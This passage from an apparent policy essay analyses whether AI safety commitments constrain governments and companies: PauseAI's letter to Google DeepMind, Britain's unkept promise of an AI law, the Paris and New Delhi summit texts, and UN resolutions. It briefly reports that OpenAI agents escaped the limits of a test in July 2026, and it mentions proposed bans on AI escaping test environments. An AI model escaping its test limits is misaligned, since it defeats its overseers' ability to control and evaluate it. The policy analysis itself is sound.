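In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories cited the Seoul text by paragraph and accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They made three demands:

- Google should accept that it has deployed a model once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
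- It should say, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and when.

The accusation was strongest on outside testing. The companies had promised at Seoul to explain how, if at all, governments were involved, but Google had declined to tell journalists whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The accusation was weaker on timing, because the companies had promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, but not to publish a report on the day of release. The complaint about a minimal model card was also somewhat out of date by August, since Google had published the longer results in April and a fuller report in late June.

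Google's use of the word "experimental" resembles British officials' reclassification of the M73 rocket. Both Google and the officials accepted the rule but denied that it covered the item in question. That spring, OpenAI similarly declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). That argument had some basis in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

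A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson also disclosed information the company had previously withheld, saying that Google had shared the model with the AI Security Institute and outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The timing of the institute's access was arguably more damaging than the late model card, because the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March and its tests could not have affected Google's decision to release it.

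Google did publish a model card at launch for its next major model, Gemini 3, in November 2025. It also said in its announcement that the institute had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had assessed the model independently. This met much of the third demand, though the parliamentarians had also wanted testing dates and a standing timetable.

The letter may have contributed to the change, but Google had other reasons to be more open. The EU's legal duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and Google had signed the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised Google DeepMind for lacking a formal audit and judged its model cards slightly less detailed than those of its closest rivals.

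### A promise by a company, not a state

xAI's record was worse than Google's. It had released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had no safety report for it when the letter appeared. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

The companies' promises got further along the four steps than the governments' did. The standard was clear enough that a breach could be identified, and critics cited it. Google reached the third step when it answered that it had complied, and it may have reached the fourth in a small way by naming its testers.

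Some of the nine companies that published their first framework after Seoul probably would not have written one without the deadline, so the promise seems to have changed what they did. But the promise was recent and easy to keep, and nobody had to use rhetorical entrapment to make them keep it. The pledge to stop development was potentially much harder to keep. The leading companies loosened their frameworks on this point as competition grew, and critics who quoted the earlier versions have not got them restored. Law is also beginning to replace the voluntary promise. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, which will make it harder to credit Seoul with any later improvement.

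The spiral model describes states. A company is easier to hold to its word in one respect, because it controls the conduct it promises. Google, for example, decides whether to publish a test result. But a chief executive does not face weekly questions in Parliament, and the companies set no date after February 2025 on which they would have to account for themselves, whereas governments had to do so at the meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna.

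The parliamentarians also targeted the company and asked nothing of British ministers, although the state's own testers had received the model late and had no power to demand it sooner. Members of the Commons and the Lords can question ministers, but they can do little more than embarrass Hassabis. Miller seems to have seen the problem. He told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation", which the British government had promised the year before.

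## Britain's promise of binding AI law

Labour's election manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election the next month. Britain still has no such law, and on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected one in a BBC interview.

Britain ought to be the easiest country to entrap on AI safety. It hosted the first summit, and its prime ministers have wanted credit for leading. It has a free press, organised campaigners and a Parliament in which ministers must answer questions. It also gave up its cluster bombs in 2008 after critics quoted ministers' own words at them. If the Bletchley and Seoul texts do not constrain the British government, they probably do little to constrain any other. But British politicians made separate promises to other governments and to their own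 voters, so the pressure for a law may not come from the summits at all.

### From the manifesto to the refusal

The pledge was linked to the Bletchley summit. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement companies had made there with a statutory code. The same month, Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, but it set no date.

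The new government softened the promise almost at once. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its planned laws for the coming session, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, and it did not include an AI bill in the accompanying list. That November Kyle, by then technology secretary, said that a law would come within a year and make the companies' voluntary agreements binding.

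Donald Trump won the American presidency the same month. In February 2025, when Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had put off the bill to stay in line with the new administration. In June they delayed it by at least another year. They now wanted a broader bill that would also settle the use of copyrighted work in training AI, which they had just disputed at length with the House of Lords. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told MPs in December 2025 that she would legislate where she saw a need, but did not commit to an AI bill.

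Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was blunter at Labour's conference, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He said there that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that would surpass human ability in nearly every field). He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

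John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese consulted, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or license, and those who copy without permission mostly risk being sued. Narayan also leaves out models that companies train in America and sell in Britain, which are the ones Labour had promised to regulate.

Ministers took a narrower step on 19 October, when they proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Smith (2026), in the hostile opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of finding out how AI-related security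 incidents happen and stopping them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations. If Smith is right, the government may indirectly acquire some of the powers in the manifesto. However, it presented the amendment as a response to cyberattacks, and the bill had not become law by the end of November.

### Which promise the critics quoted

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has made the fullest attempt to base a case for law on the summit texts. Its briefing *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for use in any country, proposes turning the safety institutes into regulators that would license the training of any model above 10²⁵ computing operations. To get a licence, a developer would have to present plans that match the Seoul commitments, including a way to shut down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. The regulator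 would also ban certain capabilities, such as escaping a test environment or improving other AI systems. ControlAI says these bans would supply the risk thresholds that governments committed at Seoul to identify.

This is a clever use of the Seoul text, because it gives content to a promise that ministers had left empty. ControlAI is much less careful with Bletchley. It says that 28 governments at Bletchley "agreed to intervene in AI development posing severe risks" and secured commitments from companies to restrict dangerous development. The signatories agreed to cooperate and to build their own policies, and the companies made their commitments six months later. A minister could rebut the claim by reading out the Declaration. The campaigners against the M85 were harder to dismiss because they quoted ministers accurately.

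ControlAI based its British campaign on the government's promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. By early December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed its statement, including Lord Browne, who had also signed the letter to Google DeepMind. They cited the scientists' 2023 warning about extinction and asked the government to keep its promise. A government spokesperson replied that existing rules applied to AI.

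Two days after newspapers reported the statement, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened by thanking PauseAI for help with his speech. According to the text published by Parallel Parliament (2025), he called for an AI bill, citing expert warnings and the examples of the EU, California and New York. He did not mention Bletchley or Seoul, although PauseAI's British branch had based its case against Google on the Seoul text only months before.

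Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, came closer. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) records her asking when the bill would come and whether it would require companies to have frontier models evaluated in advance. She added that she had put written questions to ministers and did not "completely agree with the Government that AI companies are conforming with international agreements". Her remark suggests that ministers had defended the companies' record under those agreements, and so had replied in the norm's terms. But she was talking about the companies' conduct, and did not say that Britain itself had failed to act.

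Narayan, answering for the government, did not address her point about the agreements. He said the government "do not speculate on legislation" and offered to keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation. He also argued that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and pointed out that the AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models.

In a debate on 8 January 2026, a speaker praised the last Conservative government's commitment to safety and cited the Bletchley summit and its declaration as evidence, according to an extract carried by Westminster Brief. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when the Lords discussed superintelligence later that month, the government said experts still disagreed about whether it was achievable and the institute was helping to assess the risks.

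Ministers have not disowned the Declaration's warning. The House of Lords Library notes that the present government and its predecessors have all acknowledged that people might lose control of AI, and quotes Narayan as saying that many experts take the risk seriously. Accepting the warning commits them to little, since the Declaration doesn't specify what a government that accepts it must do.

The pressure grew much stronger in September 2026, for reasons that had little to do with any text. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test, and the chair of the Commons science committee raised the incident with Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham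 to support it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). They also asked him to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Without government support, a backbench bill of this kind has almost no chance of passing.

Parliament's human rights committee then asked for a new law and an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, as reported by Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The government missed its November deadline for replying. In Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), a petition, the campaigners cited Labour's manifesto promise to regulate AI and accused Starmer of giving way to the technology companies. (The petition was no mass movement: it had 114 signatures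 towards a target of 500.)

The most detailed criticism came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs, most of them Labour, wrote that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and listed ten gaps. For example, ministers cannot demand access to a model or stop its release, and companies have no duty to report serious incidents. The first gap listed was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds, which Britain and 26 other countries had said at Seoul that they would work on by February 2025. In their summary, the MPs argued from the recent incidents and the weakness of voluntary cooperation rather than from that promise.

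### Burnham's plan for the G20

Burnham has responded to this pressure by offering international leadership. In September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The same week, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier AI, including mandatory testing before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that Britain was missing from the list, along with the United States, China, France, Japan and India.

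Because Britain wants to broker a global agreement, its decision to stay out of one is awkward to explain. Burnham said that his plan would bring such initiatives together. The former cabinet minister Darren Jones was franker, saying that the government wants to stay in step with Washington partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Jones still thought that Britain should have signed, and called the signatories its "natural allies". Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Britain did sign an international text on frontier AI in November.

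On 30 November Burnham gave the plan some content before the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government set out four "guardrails" for other countries to accept:

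- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but no bill on frontier models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated law at home.

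The plan looks more like a tactical concession than anything Britain agreed to at Bletchley did. MPs were pressing the government about managing without a law, which it wanted to keep doing. Calling for an agreement is easy, and it gives ministers a reason to wait. Burnham's private beliefs are harder to judge. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice and spoken to the heads of the laboratories, and his alarm may well be real. He accepts that AI should stay under human control, but has not so far accepted that Britain should legally require companies to keep it there.

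Burnham has also given his critics better material than the summits did, because a company either allows independent checking and rapid reporting or does not. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, started using this material at once. In an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he welcomed the four principles as close to his committee's own and asked whether the laboratories would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Rights groups asking for a bill have quoted Burnham's conference promise to be "clear-eyed" about the risks.

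### The case for waiting

Reynolds gave the government's main argument on 6 December. He said that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone, and that legally requiring independent testing before their release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He thought having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

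This argument has some merit, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and Britain has no comparable developer. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The four-point gap gives a rough idea of how many more releases might be delayed or withheld under stricter rules, although the EU differs from Britain in other ways and a short delay is much less serious than never getting a model.

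The institute's access to models is a weaker argument against legislation, because voluntary cooperation does not secure that access either. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Byrne's committee therefore wants a statutory power of access. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. The EU already does this with companies based elsewhere. Britain is a smaller market, so companies could leave it more easily, but no minister has published evidence that any of them would.

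Trade may matter as much as access, because a British AI law would add to existing disputes with the United States. The two governments agreed a technology partnership in 2025, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on the deal have only partly revived and that Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules are still in dispute. The United States has also threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

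The promise became politically harder to keep after Labour made it. In June 2024 the American government was ordering developers to share the results of their safety tests, so a British law would have gone somewhat further in the same direction. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Passing the same law then meant defying Washington, while breaking the promise had brought ministers little more than critical reports and a few uncomfortable debates.

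The government's preference for an international agreement has a similar weakness. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the G20 plan needs the support of both the United States and China. If British legislation has to wait for them, Trump can delay it by refusing to agree.

### Telling the two promises apart

| Step | Labour's manifesto | Bletchley and Seoul |
|---|---|---|
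| A standard clear enough to break | Yes, though with no date | Barely, and only on the Seoul thresholds |
| Critics cite it and claim a shortfall | Often | Rarely, mainly ControlAI |
| The government answers in its terms | Yes, until Reynolds rejected a law | In part, by defending the companies' record |
| The government changes its conduct | No | No |

The manifesto got further. For two years ministers answered critics by saying that a bill was coming, that they were still considering one or that existing law already did the job. Reynolds refused in the end, although by the logic of entrapment these replies should have made refusal harder. Unlike the reluctant EU members in Schimmelfennig's study, a British minister could evidently say in public that the law his party had promised would do harm.

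It is hard to credit the summit declarations with much of the pressure to legislate. Between November 2023 and June 2024, Britain endorsed both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but its Conservative government made no move to pass a law. That government had its own reasons, so this is only rough evidence. The parliamentary record is better evidence. There, critics who wanted a law mostly cited the manifesto, scientists or the latest incident, and they would have had all three without the declarations.

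The strongest case that Bletchley influenced Labour's promise is indirect. In 2024 Kyle described the proposed law as a way to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding, and those agreements came out of the summits, so the summits helped shape the promise. But Labour was in opposition at the time and had not signed the Bletchley declaration. It chose to go further than the government it wanted to replace, without anyone having to hold it to that text.

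## The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026

France hosted the next AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India hosted another in New Delhi a year later. Both produced declarations with far more signatories than Bletchley's but much less about safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The American position barely changed between the two summits, but the wording of the New Delhi declaration was closer to it than that of the Paris statement.

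### How the wording on safety shrank

In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the Paris signatories "commend the role" of Bletchley and Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which acknowledges that the commitments exist without adopting them. Their only specific promises on safety, in the same short paragraph, are to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Most of the statement is about access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy and open models. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, described the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but apart from praising the earlier summits, it hardly does.

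Unlike the Paris statement, the official text of the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) mentions none of the earlier summits. It also does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". One clause seems to derive from the Bletchley declaration. In 2023 the signatories affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". In New Delhi the endorsers noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later clause replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits the reference to actions.

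| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Damage to "information integrity" | None |
| Frontier models | A source of particular safety risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Developers | Have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | Made voluntary commitments, which governments "note" | Take "industry-led voluntary measures", whose importance governments recognise |
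| Governments | Will build risk-based policies | Will continue work on transparency | Recognise the importance of policies "that enable innovation" and promote the public interest |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the Bletchley Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration was no more legally binding, but a government criticised for not following a New Delhi clause can usually reply that the clause itself says it is voluntary.

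France wanted to attract investment, which gave it its own reason to shift attention away from safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for French AI at the summit. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The organisers put discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room, and other groups hastily arranged sessions on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

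### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

According to the Canadian list, 58 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The American government gave no official reason for refusing, according to the Law Gazette, so the best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit.

Vance told the delegates that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. He left before Macron argued that AI needed rules to be trusted.

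American officials had apparently tried to shape the text first. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that they wanted it to omit existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. The final statement omits existential risk but has passages on the other two. Many observers also suspected that the administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. If these accounts are right, the United States objected mostly to things other than safety, because by then the statement contained very little about safety.

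Britain gave nearly the opposite explanation, which implied that the text was too weak. A spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". This fits some of what ministers were saying at the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", which is stronger than anything in the Paris statement.

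Five months later Lord Effingham asked in the House of Lords why Britain had not signed. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, answered in a letter that repeated the February explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, and that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was hard to see what exactly the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. But UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

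The New Delhi declaration tests Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement. It has less on global governance than the Paris text, since it never mentions the UN, and it does not discuss national security at all, yet Britain endorsed it. The simpler explanation is that ministers did not want to sign without the United States in 2025 and had no such difficulty in 2026, although they may instead have changed their minds about how much a summit text should contain. The *Guardian* reported in the same month as the Paris refusal that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay in line with Washington, which supports the simpler explanation, but two decisions are too few to establish a pattern.

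### What refusing cost them

The refusals can support opposite conclusions about how much a signature matters. They may show that signing has real consequences, since a government would have no reason to turn down mere words, and American officials would have had no reason to bargain over which topics the statement mentioned. They may also show that a government can refuse with almost no consequences, in which case having signed once puts little pressure on it to sign again.

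The first view is partly right, but the cost was not the kind that entrapment requires. The Paris signatories promised so little on safety that the expected cost in the signing calculation, *p* × *c*, was close to zero. The benefit, *b*, had changed. Endorsing a text about inclusion and the UN would have annoyed many of Trump's supporters, so *b* was probably negative for the administration. If *b* is −2, say, a government refuses even when *p* is 0. For Britain, *b* was low because signing meant breaking with the United States. Neither refusal shows that officials feared being held to the declaration's words.

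Most of the signatories also seem to have thought the risk was small. EU governments approved the statement by written procedure on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) lists the procedure under "Approval of an NBI", meaning a non-binding instrument.

The evidence for the second view is better. Britain and the United States were criticised for a day or two. Britain later became coordinator of the international network of safety institutes, and the United States remained a member. Within a year both had been offered a text they could accept. Four other Bletchley countries (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the Canadian list of Paris signatories, and their absence drew much less comment.

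The United States and the United Kingdom did not have to leave the Bletchley Declaration when they refused to sign the Paris statement, because the declaration has no membership to resign. The copy on the UK Government website, updated two days after they refused, still lists both countries. Strictly speaking, their refusal contradicted nothing they had endorsed in 2023.

That may be why so few critics tried to use the Bletchley signatures. The criticism of Britain was about its reputation. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said in its *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe AI. The BBC reminded readers that Sunak had held the first safety summit. This is the kind of social pressure Schimmelfennig describes, and it relies on Britain having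 hosted Bletchley. But Dudfield did not quote any promise, and he worried mainly about misinformation, which was not what Britain had warned about in 2023.

Ó hÉigeartaigh came closest to accusing either government of breaking its word. He measured the Paris summit against Bletchley's goals and noted that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign the Paris statement, but his complaint was about the summit as a whole.

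Critics of the United States mostly attacked its domestic policy. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay on the history of the summits, condemns Trump's deregulation and the American refusal in Paris. It also treats a precautionary rule, that developers must prove models safe before releasing them, as something governments agreed at Bletchley. Some participants only suggested the rule there, and the organisers recorded it as an idea for later. Because governments had not agreed to it, critics had no clear breach to point to in 2025 and could say only that the Americans had lost interest.

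### From Biden's signature to Trump's

The United States had backed its Bletchley signature with policy, namely President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the American safety institute. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and three weeks before the Paris summit.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre continued to test models. Britain's institute and the international network also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 and continued their technical work.

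Biden's policy had gone well beyond what the Bletchley Declaration called for, so Trump could cancel most of it without contradicting the text. Critics could find almost nothing in the Declaration to use against this large reversal.

The American reversal is awkward for the spiral model, which explains how states come to be bound by their commitments. New leaders in the United States abandoned a policy that their predecessors had apparently meant, whereas new leaders in Chile and Czechoslovakia kept promises that their predecessors had made insincerely. The model can accommodate both outcomes, but only if it treats a state's earlier statements as a resource that a new government may or may not want to use.

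Rhetorical entrapment works by exposing inconsistency, which is much easier when the same people still speak for the government. Gordon Brown could not easily disown a speech he had given six months earlier. Trump, however, had said nothing at Bletchley, and his party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so keeping the order would have exposed him to the charge of breaking his word. A successor who won office by attacking a policy gains from dropping it, even if the previous government had announced it internationally.

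A promise is more likely to survive a change of government if it is written into law. Officials under George W. Bush could not simply dismiss the ban on torture as Bill Clinton's promise, because they had inherited it as a treaty and a criminal statute. The Bletchley Declaration had no legal force. An executive order falls in between, because it has legal force while it lasts but the next president can end it with a signature.

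Britain also changed government between Bletchley and Paris, but Labour wanted the reputation that Sunak had built. Twycross's letter calls Britain "one of the world's leaders in AI security", and ministers defended their refusal to sign in Paris by saying that the statement did too little for security. They had not signed the Bletchley Declaration either, but they chose to inherit it. The two governments differed in how much they cared about being seen as leaders on safety, which the revised spiral model would call a difference in social vulnerability.

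Trump later partly reversed his position. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to an accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reports that the accord calls on the companies to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent outside review. The companies also agreed to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump and AI CEOs sign AI safety pact* (2026).

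This looks like the independent evaluation that companies had accepted at Bletchley, but the resemblance is not enough to credit Bletchley with it. No prominent critic seems to have used the 2023 text to criticize the administration, and the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test that July is a much more obvious reason for a president to want outside checks.

### Who endorsed the New Delhi declaration

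Press reports differ on how many governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration because the number kept rising. The Indian government counted 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February 2026. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

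The list of countries endorsing the New Delhi declaration includes the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

India worked hard to increase the number of signatories. Journalists had expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but the government held it back for a day. The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that Friday that there was "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", which he hoped would pass 80. Common Dreams (2026) reported at that point that the United States would apparently not sign.

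The negotiators had settled the text well before the extra day, so they did not spend that day weakening it to bring the Americans in. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, differs from the final version only in minor points of spelling and grammar. It already contained the mild clause on security and every use of the word "voluntary".

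### What the text left out

Earlier drafts were somewhat bolder. The consultancy DGA Group reports in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that India had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, which was renamed the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. The new name was already in the draft of 10 February. The word "inclusivity" is missing from the final text, although it was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. DGA Group attributes these changes to "external pressure" but does not say whose.

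The United States seems the most likely source of the cuts between the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. It reportedly wanted existential risk, the environment and the UN kept out of the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration omits existential risk and the UN, and covers the environment only in a passage on energy-efficient AI. The endorsers also say that they will cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". But other governments may have wanted some of the cuts. The Paris statement called for AI based on human rights and referred to gender equality, and the New Delhi declaration mentions neither. Russia and Iran, which had not signed in Paris, probably did not object to these omissions. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's projects because they duplicated work at the UN.

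India could accept the cuts because it had aims other than safety for the summit. It was the first developing country to host one, and it hoped to show that it could unite rich and poor countries behind wider access to AI. It also wanted investment, which officials expected to exceed $200 billion over two years. The Indian groups Reliance and Adani alone pledged $210 billion between them. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure the supply chains behind AI. A quarrel with the United States over the word "safety" would have put much of this at risk for little gain.

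The leading companies also made new promises in New Delhi, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to extend safety testing to more languages. Both promises are useful, but neither follows up on the companies' promise at Seoul to set thresholds. The consultants found that politicians and executives barely mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control in the main public sessions, though people discussed all three at side events.

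### An American signature without an American concession

The day before India published the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut poorer countries out of the AI economy, and he criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear". He praised Vance for moving the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity" and advised countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic".

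The United States then endorsed a declaration in which almost every undertaking is voluntary. The endorsement is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's advice about symbolic efforts, but it doesn't conflict with the rest of his speech, because the declaration doesn't set up the global governance he rejected. A separate declaration that the United States had signed with India on the same Friday better reflects what the administration wanted. In it, the two countries promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

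Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told the news agency AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical. He said the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all", and hoped governments would build on them to create binding law.

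Russell's hope roughly matches what the spiral model offers, but critics need something to quote. The New Delhi declaration contains almost nothing quotable on safety, so it fails the first of the four steps to entrapment. It is hard to think of any conduct towards a dangerous model that would violate it. Critics who wanted to hold the United States to its word in 2026 would still do better to quote what Biden's government endorsed at Bletchley in 2023, but they would then have to explain why Trump should feel bound by it.

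Fleay criticises the spiral model for neglecting how a powerful state can change the norm itself, and that criticism applies here. The United States refused to sign a weak text in Paris, faced few consequences, and a year later signed one that was even weaker on safety. Hosts who want many signatories have a strong reason to let this happen again.

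## The UN General Assembly's AI resolutions

India gathered endorsements from 90 countries for the New Delhi declaration. The UN General Assembly, which has 193 member states, adopted three texts on AI in 2024, all without a vote. No other promises on AI have such wide formal support, and in one of the texts the Assembly asks governments to stop using certain AI systems.

### What a resolution commits a government to

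A General Assembly resolution is a formal decision of the UN's whole membership. It is binding on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and senior appointments, but the UN Charter allows the Assembly only to make recommendations on how governments should behave. The UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024) records both kinds of decision on the morning of 21 March 2024, when delegates extended the term of the UN's head of security by two years and adopted a non-binding resolution on AI.

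A General Assembly resolution can gain legal weight later. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a non-binding resolution may help show that states accept a rule as law, depending on its content and how they adopted it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was also a resolution, and in 1966 states turned most of it into two binding covenants. But a resolution can be evidence of a rule only if it states one, and most of the wording on AI is much too soft to do that.

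When the General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, its president asks whether members wish to adopt the draft and declares it adopted if nobody objects. This shows only that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, not that every government agreed. The recorded vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was more informative, because eight states, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, had to abstain in public.

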